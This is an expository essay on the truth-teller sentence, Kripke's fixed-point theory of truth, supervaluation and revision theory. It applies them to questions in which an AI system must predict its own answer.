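# The truth-teller sentence as a model of an AI predicting its own answer

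## What the truth-teller sentence is and how an AI can be asked a question like it

The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". Philosophers usually discuss it as the lesser-known companion of the liar, "This sentence is false", which produces a contradiction and which people have argued about since antiquity. We can call the truth-teller either true or false without contradiction, and no fact about language or the world seems to favour either verdict. A question to an AI system can have the same structure. If we ask a chatbot that can reply only "yes" or "no" the question "Will your answer to this question be yes?", either answer will be right.

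A truth-teller (τ) is a sentence that says only that it is itself true, and a liar (λ) is a sentence that says only that it is itself false or not true.

### Supposing each sentence true, then false

We can test a sentence of this sort by supposing first that it is true and then that it is false. For λ, both suppositions lead to a contradiction. If λ is true, then things are as it states, so it is false. If λ is false, then things are not as it states, so it is not false and must be true.

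If we suppose τ is true, then things are as it states, so it is true, as we supposed. If we suppose τ is false, then things are not as it states, so it is not true, which also agrees with what we supposed. In *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, Stephen Yablo (2015) calls the liar's truth value overdetermined and the truth-teller's underdetermined.

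The argument against λ assumes that every sentence is either true or false. Someone who gives up that assumption can say that "This sentence is false" is neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* entry explains why this does not help with "This sentence is not true". The contradiction returns because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true. No comparable contradiction arises for the truth-teller, and allowing a third verdict may only add one more that it could consistently have.

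Let v be the value of a sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The liar requires v = 1 − v, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The truth-teller requires v = v, which both satisfy. A value is consistent if it meets the condition, and the condition determines a value only if no other value meets it. So "true" is a consistent value for τ, but nothing determines it. This is different from ignorance. Most people do not know the trillionth digit of pi, but there is a digit to find out, whereas v = v is all the information there is about the value of τ.

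A sentence can refer to itself without causing this trouble. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, the philosopher Saul Kripke (1975) gives the example of a sentence named Jack, which reads "Jack is short". Jack is about itself, and we can tell that it is true by seeing that it is short. To find out whether the truth-teller is true, we would already have to know whether it is true. Kripke calls a sentence ungrounded when trying to determine whether it is true leads only to more claims about truth.

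Ordinary remarks can end up in this position by accident. Kripke gives an example of this for paradox, in which Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Jones has said nothing else on the subject, and Nixon's other assertions are evenly split between true and false, each of the two statements is true if and only if it is false. If Jones instead says that most of Nixon's assertions are *true*, the contradiction disappears. Each statement is then true if and only if the other is, so both can be true or both false. If Nixon had told the truth a couple more times elsewhere, both would simply be true. Nobody could tell from the wording alone which of these cases holds.

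### "Will your answer be yes?" and "Will your answer be no?"

A self-prediction question asks a system about its own answer. If a system that must reply "yes" or "no" is asked "Will your answer to this question be yes?", either reply is correct: "yes" because the system answered yes, and "no" because it did not. If it is asked "Will your answer to this question be no?", either reply is wrong: "yes" because the system did not answer no, and "no" because it did. The first question behaves like the truth-teller sentence τ and the second like the liar sentence λ.

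Logicians have used a pair of questions about the answerer's own reply in a puzzle about three gods, one who always speaks truly, one who always lies and one who answers at random. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) solves it by first asking a god whether he will answer with the word that means no in his language. The truthful god cannot answer truthfully, so his head explodes. Asking whether he will answer with the word that means yes does the same to the liar, so two questions are enough to identify any god. The cases without an explosion resemble the truth-teller. The truthful god can answer the yes-question with either word and speak truly, and the lying god can answer the no-question with either word and lie. Whether a question leaves its answer open therefore depends partly on the standard the answerer is trying to meet.

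The gods in the puzzle and a chatbot can both avoid contradiction by declining to answer. In the later version of the puzzle in Wheeler and Barahona's *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved*, both the truthful and the lying god can stay silent when they could give either word only on condition of giving the other. A chatbot can likewise reply "I can't say" to the no-question. Since it did not answer no, "no" correctly describes what happened, but it would have been false if the chatbot had given it as its answer.

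The no-question has a counterpart in the theory of programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine with access to its own code that consults an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do. The machine asks whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints the opposite of the reply. Either definite reply is wrong, and the only consistent outcome is that the machine prints 1 with probability exactly one half. If the machine instead prints the oracle's reply, either reply is correct.

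A question of this kind can refer to its own answer less directly. Suppose a system has answered twenty yes-or-no questions, ten with "yes" and ten with "no", and the twenty-first is "Will most of your twenty-one answers be yes?" Either answer would be correct, because the twenty-first answer decides the majority. If the system had already answered "yes" twelve times, only "yes" would be correct.

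These questions need not be yes-or-no questions either. Asked for the third word of the reply it is now giving, a system can say "It is banana" and be right, but "It is granite" would have been just as right. Multiple-choice tests can also have more than one consistent answer. *Immensely Questionable Tests* (Agarwal, Bernhoft and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that ask only how many of the choices are correct, where the choices are positive integers, and finds that ambiguity and paradox arise quickly. For example, a test with the choices 1, 2 and 2 is ambiguous because an answer key that marks only the 1 is consistent, and so is a key that marks both 2s.

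Once the system has replied "yes" to the question, the log contains a yes, which makes the reply true, whereas writing τ on a blackboard does not make τ true. "Is your answer to this question correct?" would be a closer match, since "yes" amounts to the truth-teller and "no" to the liar. The yes-question resembles the truth-teller before the system replies, when correctness gives no guidance on which reply to give.

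### Four questions a system can face about itself

Researchers who study self-prediction in language models mostly ask a model what it would answer to a prompt other than the one it is answering. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) show a model a prompt inside a hypothetical and ask for a property of the output it would give, such as the second character. They then run the model on the prompt itself, in a separate context, and compare. After GPT-4o was trained on its own past behaviour, its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o had been trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour.

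Researchers disagree about how much models know about themselves in this sense. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models for the k-th word of their own reply to a prompt, with k up to ten and no written reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%, and across all the paper's tasks models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found almost no such advantage. They asked twelve models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pushback, and the models' direct descriptions of themselves barely correlated with their behaviour (+0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar figure (+0.28). The two results may be compatible, since the first mostly concerns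 single replies and the second concerns rates across many situations.

Both teams could mark the predictions right or wrong, and this is what matters for the comparison with the truth-teller. Within one exchange, the model's reply to the other prompt does not depend on what it predicts now, so there is a fact to get right. That independence can fail over a longer period. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changed the behaviour it was learning to predict.

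A question about *the answer the system is giving now* concerns a fact that doesn't exist until the system replies. The yes-question is the purest example. Before the reply, a prediction has nothing to match except whatever in the system is about to produce that reply.

The question "Will another copy of you, given this prompt, answer yes?" is harder to classify. The copy may be running on another continent, or may have finished yesterday, so the present answer does not cause the copy's answer, but the two can still be correlated. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that only makes predictions and is stateless, meaning that its output depends on the current query and not on any memory of earlier ones. If such a system is also free of randomness, two copies given the same query must give the same answer. Either answer,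 "yes" or "no", is then correct if the system gives it, as with the yes-question.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer differently. If each copy independently says "yes" with probability q, an answer about the other copy is correct when the two agree, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.82 at q = 0.9 and only 0.5 at q = 0.5. It reaches 1 only when the system always says yes or always says no. A designer who wanted accurate answers would therefore have a reason to move q to 0 or 1, but no reason to prefer one over the other. The other copy's answer is causally independent of the present answer, but it does not give the system an independent target, because both answers depend on q.

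There is little evidence on how models deal with their copies. Naphade and colleagues had a model write ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh instance of the same model identified the word from these clues more than 90% of the time. However, in that task a message passes between the two instances, and they receive different prompts. Binder and colleagues found that training models to predict themselves did not make them better at coordinating with copies.

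The remaining question is about *what will happen in the world once someone reads the answer*. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of a start-up's success, which may sway the investors who read it, so that a high number and a low number would each come true if announced. How much the outcome depends on the forecast is a matter of degree. A forecast has no effect on an eclipse, and even the start-up has a product and competitors whatever the forecast says. The more the readers' reaction decides the outcome, the closer the question comes to the truth-teller.

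### What the given answer rests on

A natural way to explain a system's answer is to say that the answer is correct and the system is good at finding correct answers. This explains why a calculator shows 56 for seven times eight, but not why a system answers "yes" to the yes-question, because "no" would have been equally correct. If a system says "yes" in all of a thousand runs, checking its accuracy won't show why it never said "no", since a thousand "no" answers would have been just as accurate.

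People meet a version of this when they make up their minds. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* describe the philosopher David Velleman's view that an intention is a self-fulfilling belief: the agent does the thing as a result of believing that she will. She can therefore correctly affirm either of two incompatible statements about what she will do, which Velleman thinks tells us a good deal about freedom. We may be content to say that a human being in this position chose, but that answer is less comfortable for an AI system that people consult because it is supposed to report and not to choose. Heitzig objects that an oracle that picks one of several self-fulfilling forecasts decides "on grounds the question never supplied".

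When consistency leaves several answers open, the answer given may rest on nothing, just as nothing about a fair coin favours heads. It may also rest on a starting assumption, such as that a claim counts as false until something shows it to be true, or on a rule somebody set beforehand, such as "where both replies would be correct, say no". Or it may rest on how the system was built, including the text it learned from, the weights training produced, and even a slight tendency to prefer whichever word the prompt mentioned last. These possibilities can overlap, since a developer may train a rule into the weights, and a default in the code may have got there without anyone choosing it.

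## Kripke's account: a sentence with no value unless one is supplied

An answer can lack a basis because the rules for answering never settle the question. Kripke's theory of truth gives a precise version of this for sentences. It starts from facts that don't involve truth, such as the colour of snow, and extends the word "true" to more and more sentences by a fixed rule. This process never gives the truth-teller a value. But if someone assigns it one by hand, the rule preserves whichever value they chose.

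### Teaching someone the word "true"

Kripke asks us to imagine explaining "true" to someone who does not yet understand it. We tell the learner to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert it, and to deny that it is true exactly when they would deny it. The learner can apply this rule at once to "Snow is white". At first the rule does not help with sentences that already contain "true", but that changes as the learner goes on. Suppose "Snow is white" was printed in the *New York Daily News* on October 7, 1971. Once the learner has called "Snow is white" true, they can assert "Some sentence printed in the *New York Daily News*, October 7, 1971, is true", and then call that sentence true as well.

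The formal version adds the word "true" to a language whose other words already have fixed meanings. Two lists give the meaning of "true" at each stage, one of the things it applies to and one of the things it does not. Both lists start empty. We evaluate every sentence we can, put the true ones on the first list and the false ones on the second, and then evaluate again using the new lists.

Some sentences will have parts without a value, so we need rules for those. Kripke mostly uses the rules of the logician Stephen Kleene:

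- "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A or B" is true as soon as one half is true, and false if both halves are false.
- "A and B" is false as soon as one half is false, and true if both halves are true.
- "Everything is F" is false as soon as one thing is not F, and true if each thing is F.

In all other cases the compound has no value. A sentence without a value is on neither list; it does not have a third truth value alongside true and false.

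### A small language worked by hand

We can run the process on a language with six sentences, including the truth-teller τ and the liar λ. A dash means that the sentence has no value at that stage.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Snow is white | true | true | true | true |
| B: A is true | – | true | true | true |
| C: B is true | – | – | true | true |
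| D: A or λ | true | true | true | true |
| τ: τ is true | – | – | – | – |
| λ: λ is not true | – | – | – | – |

At stage 0 the lists are empty, so we can evaluate A by looking at snow but cannot yet evaluate B. D is already true, because A is true and one true half is enough. At stage 1 the first list contains A and D. B is now true, since A is on the list. C depends on B, so it becomes true at stage 2. Stage 3 changes nothing, so the process ends.

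To evaluate τ we look for τ on the lists, and it isn't on either. It can't get there later. If there were a first stage at which τ had a value, τ would have to be on one of the lists at that stage, and a sentence gets onto a list only by having had a value at an earlier stage. So τ never gets a value. The same argument works for λ, so this process doesn't distinguish the two sentences.

### Why the process stops

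Adding sentences to the lists never changes a value already assigned, so the lists can only grow. This property is called monotonicity. The Kleene rules have it because they give a sentence a value only when filling in the missing values of its parts could not change the result. For example, if A is true and B has no value yet, "A or B" is true, because it would be true whatever value B received.

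In a richer language the finite stages may not be enough. Consider the infinite series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", "''Snow is white' is true' is true", and so on. Each member gets its value one stage after the one before it. At every finite stage some members still have no value, so the sentence "Every member of this series is true" has no value either. Kripke adds a stage ω after all the finite ones, and its lists combine the lists from every finite stage. The sentence about the series is true at stage ω, and the process continues to ω + 1 and beyond.

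The process can't keep adding sentences forever, because the language has a fixed stock of them and no sentence ever leaves a list. At some stage, evaluating every sentence gives back the same two lists that stage started with. This is a fixed point, where each sentence has the same value as the statement that it is true. For the language of arithmetic, the process stops at what logicians call the first nonrecursive ordinal, a stage so far along that no computer program could lay out an ordering of that length.

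The fixed point we reach this way is also the smallest one, so any sentence that has a value in it has the same value in every other fixed point. The empty lists are contained in any fixed point F. If the lists at some stage are contained in F, then by monotonicity the next lists are contained in what the rule produces from F, which is F itself. Pooling lists contained in F also gives lists contained in F, so the fixed point we reach is contained in F.

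The stages make the process easy to follow, but the result does not depend on them. Fitting (1986), in *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, derives the smallest fixed point from monotonicity alone. Let Φ(X) be the verdicts that the rule produces from a collection of verdicts X, and write X ≤ Y when Y contains everything in X. Let P be the part common to every X with Φ(X) ≤ X. For each such X, P ≤ X, so Φ(P) ≤ Φ(X) ≤ X. Since this holds for every such X, Φ(P) ≤ P. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(Φ(P)) ≤ Φ(P), so Φ(P) is also one of these collections, and P ≤ Φ(P). Hence Φ(P) = P. (The argument needs at least one X with Φ(X) ≤ X, and Fitting proves that there is one.) So the absence of τ from the smallest fixed point does not depend on the order in which anyone evaluates the sentences.

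In the theory of programs, least fixed points of this kind also define what a recursive program returns. Heitzig uses one to determine the range of probabilities an oracle reports.

### Supplying a value for τ

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value in the smallest fixed point, and ungrounded otherwise. A, B, C and D are grounded, while τ and λ are not. To tell τ and λ apart, we have to look at other fixed points, which we can reach by starting with lists that aren't empty.

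Suppose we put τ on the "true" list before we begin. At stage 0, "τ is true" comes out true because τ is on the list, so τ goes onto the list for stage 1, and the same thing happens at every later stage. The other sentences get their values as before, and the process ends in a fixed point in which τ is true. If we put τ on the "false" list instead, it stays false in the same way.

If we put λ on the "true" list, "λ is not true" comes out false, so λ belongs on the "false" list at the next stage. From there it comes out true and has to move back. (The revision theory of truth starts from this kind of alternation.) λ therefore has no value in any fixed point, which is Kripke's definition of a paradoxical sentence.

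A fixed point in which τ is false is as easy to build as one in which τ is true, which is why Kripke calls the choice of a value for τ arbitrary. τ has a value in every maximal fixed point, which is a fixed point to which we can add no further truth values. But τ is true in some maximal fixed points and false in others, so requiring a maximal fixed point means that τ must have a value but doesn't determine which one.

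Deciding the value of one truth-teller also doesn't settle the value of the next. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, points out that a language like this contains infinitely many logically independent truth-tellers. For any finite number of them, each possible pattern of "true", "false" and "neither" occurs in some fixed point. Ten truth-tellers have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such patterns, and all of them obey the rule for "true".

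Whether τ has no value depends on whether the smallest fixed point is the right one. Kripke thinks it is probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth, since our instructions to the learner produce it. But he is not sure there is a fact about which fixed point natural language uses, and he says that the others never conflict with the instructions. The mathematics supports the conditional claim that if nobody supplies a value for τ, the rule will not generate one.

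### Sentence (12) and values without rivals

Some ungrounded sentences are less arbitrary than τ. Kripke's example is his sentence (12), which reads "Either (12) or its negation is true". To evaluate (12), we must already know whether (12) or its negation is true, so the process starting from empty lists never gives it a value. But (12) cannot be false, because its negation would then be true, which would make (12) true. It can be true without contradiction, so some fixed points make it true and none make it false.

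Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if no other fixed point conflicts with any value it gives a sentence. A sentence has an intrinsic value if it has a value in some intrinsic fixed point. There is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which assigns as many values as possible without making an arbitrary choice. Sentence (12) is true in it. τ has no value there, because τ is true in some fixed points and false in others.

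It isn't enough for a sentence to have only one possible value, because that value may depend on another sentence that could be either true or false. For example, under the Kleene rules, "τ or not τ" is true in some fixed points and false in none, just like (12). But those rules make an "or" sentence true only when at least one of its halves is true, so we have to make τ true or false before "τ or not τ" can be true.

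| Sentence (under the Kleene rules) | True in some fixed point? | False in some fixed point? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | yes | no | grounded |
| (12) | yes | no | ungrounded, intrinsic |
| τ or not τ | yes | no | ungrounded, not intrinsic |
| τ | yes | yes | ungrounded, not intrinsic |
| λ | no | no | paradoxical |

Walsh noticed that Kripke explains "grounded" and "paradoxical" in terms of what value a sentence *could* have, but never explains "intrinsic" that way. Walsh proves that Kripke couldn't have. The middle rows of the table show why, since sentence (12) and "τ or not τ" have the same possible values (true or none), but only one is intrinsic. To find out whether a value is free of arbitrary choices, we have to look at what else it depends on.

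One self-prediction question behaves like (12). Suppose a system may reply "yes" or "no" or decline to answer, and someone asks it, "Will you answer this question with a yes or a no?" Nothing outside the exchange makes the system say "yes", but "yes" is the only answer it could correctly give, since "no" is itself a yes-or-no answer.

A developer could therefore choose between policies that differ in how many questions the system answers. A system modelled on the smallest fixed point answers only when the answer traces back to independent facts, so it declines the question just described. One modelled on the largest intrinsic fixed point says "yes" to that question but declines "Will your answer to this question be yes?" To get an answer to the latter, the developer needs something like a maximal fixed point and a way of choosing between "yes" and "no".

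### Nixon, Dean and the limits of a filter

Before Kripke, the standard way to avoid the liar was Alfred Tarski's hierarchy, in which each use of "true" belongs to a numbered level and can apply only to sentences of lower levels. Kripke objects that speakers often cannot know what level they need. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, says:

- All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false.

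And suppose Nixon says:

- Everything Dean says about Watergate is false.

Each man means to include the other's remark. On Tarski's approach at least one of them must fail to do so, because two sentences cannot each be on a higher level than the other. Yet we can often work out who is right. If Dean has said at least one other true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true. If something else Nixon said about Watergate was true, Dean's statement is false, and we can see this without considering Nixon's remark about Dean.

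The staged construction gives the same results. Let α be the earliest stage at which one of Dean's other statements is true. Nixon's statement becomes false at stage α + 1. If Dean is right, his statement becomes true at stage α + 2 or later, because Nixon's must have a truth value first. Neither speaker has to pick a level in advance, since a statement can, in Kripke's phrase, "seek its own level".

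If instead everything else both men have said about Watergate is false, then Dean's statement is true if and only if Nixon's is false. One statement must be true and the other false, but either could be the true one. This pair has the same problem as the truth-teller, though neither man has mentioned himself or used the word "true", and both could have said the same words the day before without this problem.

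As with Jones's remark about Nixon, we cannot tell from the wording alone whether these statements are grounded. Kripke therefore calls ordinary statements about truth *risky* and concludes that no test of form or meaning can screen out the bad cases. Even experts can miss one. Bertrand Russell reportedly asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and regarded Moore's "no" as the only falsehood Moore ever uttered. Kripke notes that if everything else Moore said was true, the "no" was paradoxical, not simply false. We can add that a "yes" would in that case have been a truth-teller, because its truth would have depended only on itself.

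People could easily ask a chatbot Moore's question, "Have all your answers in this conversation been correct, including this one?" If the chatbot has made a mistake earlier, "no" is correct and "yes" is false. If it has made no mistakes, "no" is a liar sentence and "yes" is a truth-teller sentence. A filter that reads only the wording of the prompt couldn't distinguish these two cases. It would also need the record of the conversation and a judgement on whether each earlier answer was correct.

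### Closing off, after which τ is false

The learner who follows the rule for "true" never calls τ true, but also can't say that τ is not true. Under the rule, denying that τ is true requires denying τ, and the learner has no grounds for that either.

The learner can't say that τ is neither true nor false. That would mean that τ is not true and that "not τ" is not true. In a fixed point, "τ is not true" has the same value as "not τ", and "'not τ' is not true" has the same value as τ. So the claim amounts to "not τ, and τ", which cannot be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this calculation for the liar and says that a central problem for this type of theory is that it can't state its own solution. Some philosophers, including Hartry Field, add a further notion such as "determinately true", so that they can at least say that the liar is not determinately true. But the same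 kind of problem then arises for a sentence that says of itself that it is not determinately true.

Kripke offers a way to say that τ is not true, which he calls closing off. He takes a finished fixed point and declares that "true" does not apply to anything outside its "true" list. Sentences without a value, such as τ, then count as not true. Since τ says that τ is true, τ is false.

The drawback of closing off the language is that "true" no longer applies to every sentence that holds in it. λ is the sentence "λ is not true", so it holds in the closed-off language precisely because "true" does not apply to it. Likewise, "not τ" holds but is not "true". The word "true" still describes the language as it was before we closed it off, and describing the new language takes another word, from a language outside it. Kripke remarks that the ghost of Tarski's hierarchy is still with us.

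τ is false here because we started with empty lists and then treated the absence of a verdict as a denial. If we had put τ on the "true" list at the start, closing off would have left it true. Kripke regards closing off as something speakers do when they reflect on how the process went, and he thinks one could defend the original understanding of "true", with its gaps, as the primary one. Čulina, in *How to Conquer the Liar*, argues that the right model is the largest intrinsic fixed point together with its closed-off version. That choice makes (12) true, but τ still has no value before closing off and is false afterwards.

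### Supervaluation

Under the Kleene rules, neither "τ or not τ" nor "if λ then λ" has a value in the smallest fixed point. Many people find this hard to accept because "τ or not τ" seems true by logic alone, even if we don't know what to say about τ.

Kripke shows that the construction also works with a different way of handling gaps, called supervaluation, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had devised for sentences containing names that refer to nothing. Instead of calculating the value of a compound from its parts, we consider every way of completing the unfinished meaning of "true". In each completion, every sentence is either on the "true" list or not, so there are no gaps and ordinary logic applies. We then count a sentence as true if it comes out true in all the completions, and as false if it comes out false in all of them. If X is the current list of truths, then

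φ is true given X if and only if φ holds in every admissible completion X′ of X.

In some completions "true" applies to τ, and in others it does not. τ is true in the first kind of completion and false in the second, so it has no value. "τ or not τ" is true in both kinds, so it is true. "λ or not λ" is true for the same reason. The completions don't have to be fixed points. If "true" applies to λ in a completion, λ is false in that completion. That would be unacceptable in a finished theory of truth, but here the completion is only one of the possibilities we check.

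This method is also monotone. As we add verdicts, fewer completions agree with all of them, and more sentences are true in every remaining completion. So we can run the stages as before and reach a smallest fixed point, in which every theorem of classical logic is true. Fitting shows that applying supervaluation to a consistent starting set gives everything the Kleene rules derive from that set, along with further sentences.

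### Which completions to allow

Much depends on which completions count as "admissible". Dopico and Hayashi (2024), in *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth*, compare four versions. The most permissive allows any X′ that contains all the sentences in X. This is too permissive, because one of these completions puts every sentence on the "true" list. No sentence of the form "φ is not true" can hold in that completion, so none can be true in the theory, not even "'0 = 1' is not true". We could still make τ true by putting it on the list at the start, but we could never make it false, since "not τ" amounts to "τ is not true". A seemingly neutral choice of completions would therefore favor truth over falsity for τ, when the two were supposed to be on a par.

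The other three versions add a restriction:

- Completions must respect earlier denials, so that if "not φ" is already on the list, φ may not join it. This amounts to Kripke's basic version.
- Completions must be *consistent*, so that none of them contains a sentence together with its negation.
- Completions must be *maximal consistent*, which means that they are consistent and that adding any further sentence would make them inconsistent. Such a completion contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ.

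Their effects on the truth-teller in the smallest fixed point are as follows, where a dash again means no value.

| Sentence | Kleene rules | Respect earlier denials | Consistent | Maximal consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | – | – | – | – |
| τ or not τ | – | true | true | true |
| τ and "not τ" are not both true | – | – | true | true |
| Either τ is true or "not τ" is true | – | – | – | true |

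None of the restrictions gives τ a value, but they change what we can say about the gap. Consistent completions never put both τ and its negation on the list, but they can leave both off. Maximal consistent completions always include exactly one of them, so it becomes true that one of the two is true, even though neither of them is.

This last result conflicts with the general principle that whatever is true is so. If "Either λ is true or 'not λ' is true" is true, the principle implies that either λ is true or "not λ" is true, and both options lead to the liar's usual contradiction. A theory that uses maximal consistent completions therefore has to give up the principle. Kripke warns that the formula needs care, since every fixed point has some sentence for which neither it nor its negation is true.

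Dopico and Hayashi also measure how much arithmetic a theory of truth can prove when its axioms describe each version. Andrea Cantini had already shown that a theory for the consistent version goes well beyond predicative mathematics, which avoids defining a set by reference to a totality that includes it. Dopico and Hayashi find that a theory for the version with earlier denials is equally strong. But their theory for the maximal consistent version, in which every sentence or its negation counts as true, proves much less, only as much as the standard theory based on the Kleene rules.

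### What supervaluation gives up

The Kleene rules are compositional, meaning that the values of the two halves of an "or" sentence determine the value of the whole. Supervaluation is not compositional, because the value also depends on how the halves are related. For example, τ and λ both lack a value, and so does "τ or λ", since a completion that calls λ true and τ not true makes both halves false. But "τ or not τ" is true, even though its halves also lack values. Kripke presents the schemes as tools to explore and does not choose between them. He adds that supervaluation loses some of its appeal if we think that logic applies to propositions and that a sentence like τ fails to express one.

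Supervaluation also has the technical drawback that no set of axioms can pick out exactly its fixed points, even if we take the natural numbers for granted, though this is possible for the Kleene rules. Dopico, Nicolai and Stern (2025), in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited*, explain that the problem arises because checking whether a list is a fixed point requires surveying all the admissible ways of extending it, and there are uncountably many. In 2018, Johannes Stern proposed avoiding this survey by taking the sentences that the Kleene rules make true and adding whatever follows from them by ordinary logic and arithmetic. "τ or not τ" would still be true, because logic proves it.

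The 2025 paper corrects errors in Stern's original argument, and several of its counterexamples use truth-tellers. Stern had treated two formal versions of his idea as equivalent. Dopico and colleagues show that they differ. They start each version from the single claim "τ₀ or τ₁", where τ₀ and τ₁ are two truth-tellers. One version keeps the claim forever, although neither half is ever true and logic does not prove it. This version accepts any starting list of claims without checking it, so the list has to be justified some other way. The other version rejects the claim because nothing supports it, but it can declare φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on true for every number and still fail to declare "φ(n) for every n" true. The repaired project therefore offers a choice between two theories, each with part of what Stern wanted.

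The example also shows that supervaluation does not make every "or" sentence with undecided halves true. "τ or not τ" is true because every completion makes it true, but some completions make "τ₁ is false or τ₂ is false" untrue by making both τ₁ and τ₂ true. Dopico and colleagues prove that in the version that respects earlier denials, a consistent fixed point can contain this second claim only if it also contains one of its halves, so we can't stipulate that at least one of two truth-tellers is false without saying which. With maximal consistent completions we can, because any such completion that contains the claim must also contain one of its halves.

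The paper cites a result of John Burgess that no supervaluational fixed point contains "λ₁ if and only if λ₂", where λ₁ and λ₂ are liar sentences built in exactly the same way. The biconditional is missing even though it seems obvious that the two sentences must have the same status, because some completion always puts one liar on the "true" list and leaves the other off. Supervaluation preserves the truths of logic, but the equivalence of two sentences built alike is not a truth of logic.

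Dopico (2025), in *Supervaluations, truth, and intutionistic logic*, replaces the classical logic inside the completions with intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" in general and proves an "or" only when it can prove one of the halves. Dopico's completions are branching structures in which "true" may apply to more sentences at later points. At a point where "true" does not yet apply to τ but could later, τ does not hold, and "not τ" doesn't hold either, because it would exclude the later possibility. So "τ or not τ" is no longer guaranteed to be true, though "if τ then τ" still is. One of the theories that Dopico builds this way is fully compositional and still as strong as the intuitionistic counterpart of Cantini's benchmark, which may refute a conjecture by Volker Halbach that compositional theories of truth cannot go beyond predicative mathematics. Supervaluation can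 therefore be made compositional, but only by giving up the guaranteed truth of "τ or not τ", which made it attractive for τ.

### "I will answer yes or I will answer no"

Suppose someone asks a system "Will your answer to this question be yes?" and it has not yet replied. Neither "I will answer yes" nor "I will answer no" is settled so far. Can the system correctly say "I will answer yes or I will answer no"?

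Under the Kleene rules the statement has no value, because neither half has one. This is true even if the developer has restricted the system to these two words. The restriction applies to the two answers together, but the Kleene rule for "or" uses only the value of each half.

Under supervaluation, the value of "I will answer yes or I will answer no" depends on which completions we admit, and for an AI system these correspond to the outputs it can produce. If the system must say "yes" or "no", every completion contains one of the two replies and the statement is true, as in the maximal consistent version. If it can also decline, some completions contain neither reply, and the statement has no value. The system can still say "I will answer yes or I will not", which is true in every completion. On Dopico's intuitionistic approach, even this sentence isn't true until something settles one of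 its halves.

For a system that has to reply, the supervaluational verdict seems better. An engineer who has limited the output to "yes" or "no" knows that one of them will appear, without knowing which. It would be strange if the engineer could say this with complete confidence but the system could not. Someone who hears "I will answer yes or I will answer no" may still reasonably ask which it will be, and the statement's only grounds, the list of permitted replies, don't answer that question.

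## Views on which the truth-teller has a value, or could have either

Kripke's process begins without assigning any sentence a truth value, and it never assigns one to τ. Some philosophers instead assume that τ, like any other sentence, is either true or not true. They then have to explain what makes it one or the other.

### Revising a guess

Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently developed the revision theory of truth in the early 1980s, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap wrote the standard book on it in 1993. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, the theory aims to model the reasoning that a sentence like λ leads to, while other theories try to block that reasoning.

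We begin with a hypothesis, which is a guess about which sentences are true. The guess covers every sentence, so there are no gaps. We then evaluate every sentence by ordinary logic as if the guess were right, and the results become the next hypothesis. Let hₙ(S) be 1 if the n-th hypothesis counts S as true and 0 if it does not. The rule is

hₙ₊₁(S) = the value S would have if "true" applied to exactly the sentences with hₙ = 1.

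For τ this gives hₙ₊₁(τ) = hₙ(τ), and for λ it gives hₙ₊₁(λ) = 1 − hₙ(λ). The resulting series of hypotheses is a revision sequence.

| Sentence and starting guess | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white, guessed not true | not true | true | true | true | true |
| τ, guessed true | true | true | true | true | true |
| τ, guessed not true | not true | not true | not true | not true | not true |
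| λ, guessed true | true | not true | true | not true | true |
| λ, guessed not true | not true | true | not true | true | not true |

A wrong guess about snow is corrected after one step. A guess about τ never changes, and a guess about λ changes at every step. So the theory separates τ from λ, whereas both lack a value in Kripke's smallest fixed point. It also makes "τ or not τ" true from step 1 onwards, whatever we guessed.

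The guess doesn't always matter when a sentence refers to its own truth. Kripke's sentence (12), "Either (12) or its negation is true", ends up true whatever the guess. Ordinary logic makes exactly one of (12) and its negation true, so after one step the hypothesis counts exactly one of them as true. This makes (12) true at step 2, and it stays true.

Two sentences that each say the other is true may never settle on stable values. If we guess that both are true, or that neither is, nothing changes. If we guess that only one is true, they exchange values at every step, even though they could consistently have the same value. This happens because we revise both sentences at once. If we revised one and then used its new value to revise the other, they would agree immediately. Two AI systems that each predict the other's answer by copying its last one could get stuck in the same way.

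As in Kripke's construction, some sentences need infinitely many steps to settle, so the sequence continues with a stage ω. A sentence that has settled on a value by then keeps it. For the rest, Gupta and Belnap allow either value, Herzberger makes them all not true, and Gupta originally proposed restoring their starting values. These differences affect λ but not τ, because the value of τ never changes before stage ω.

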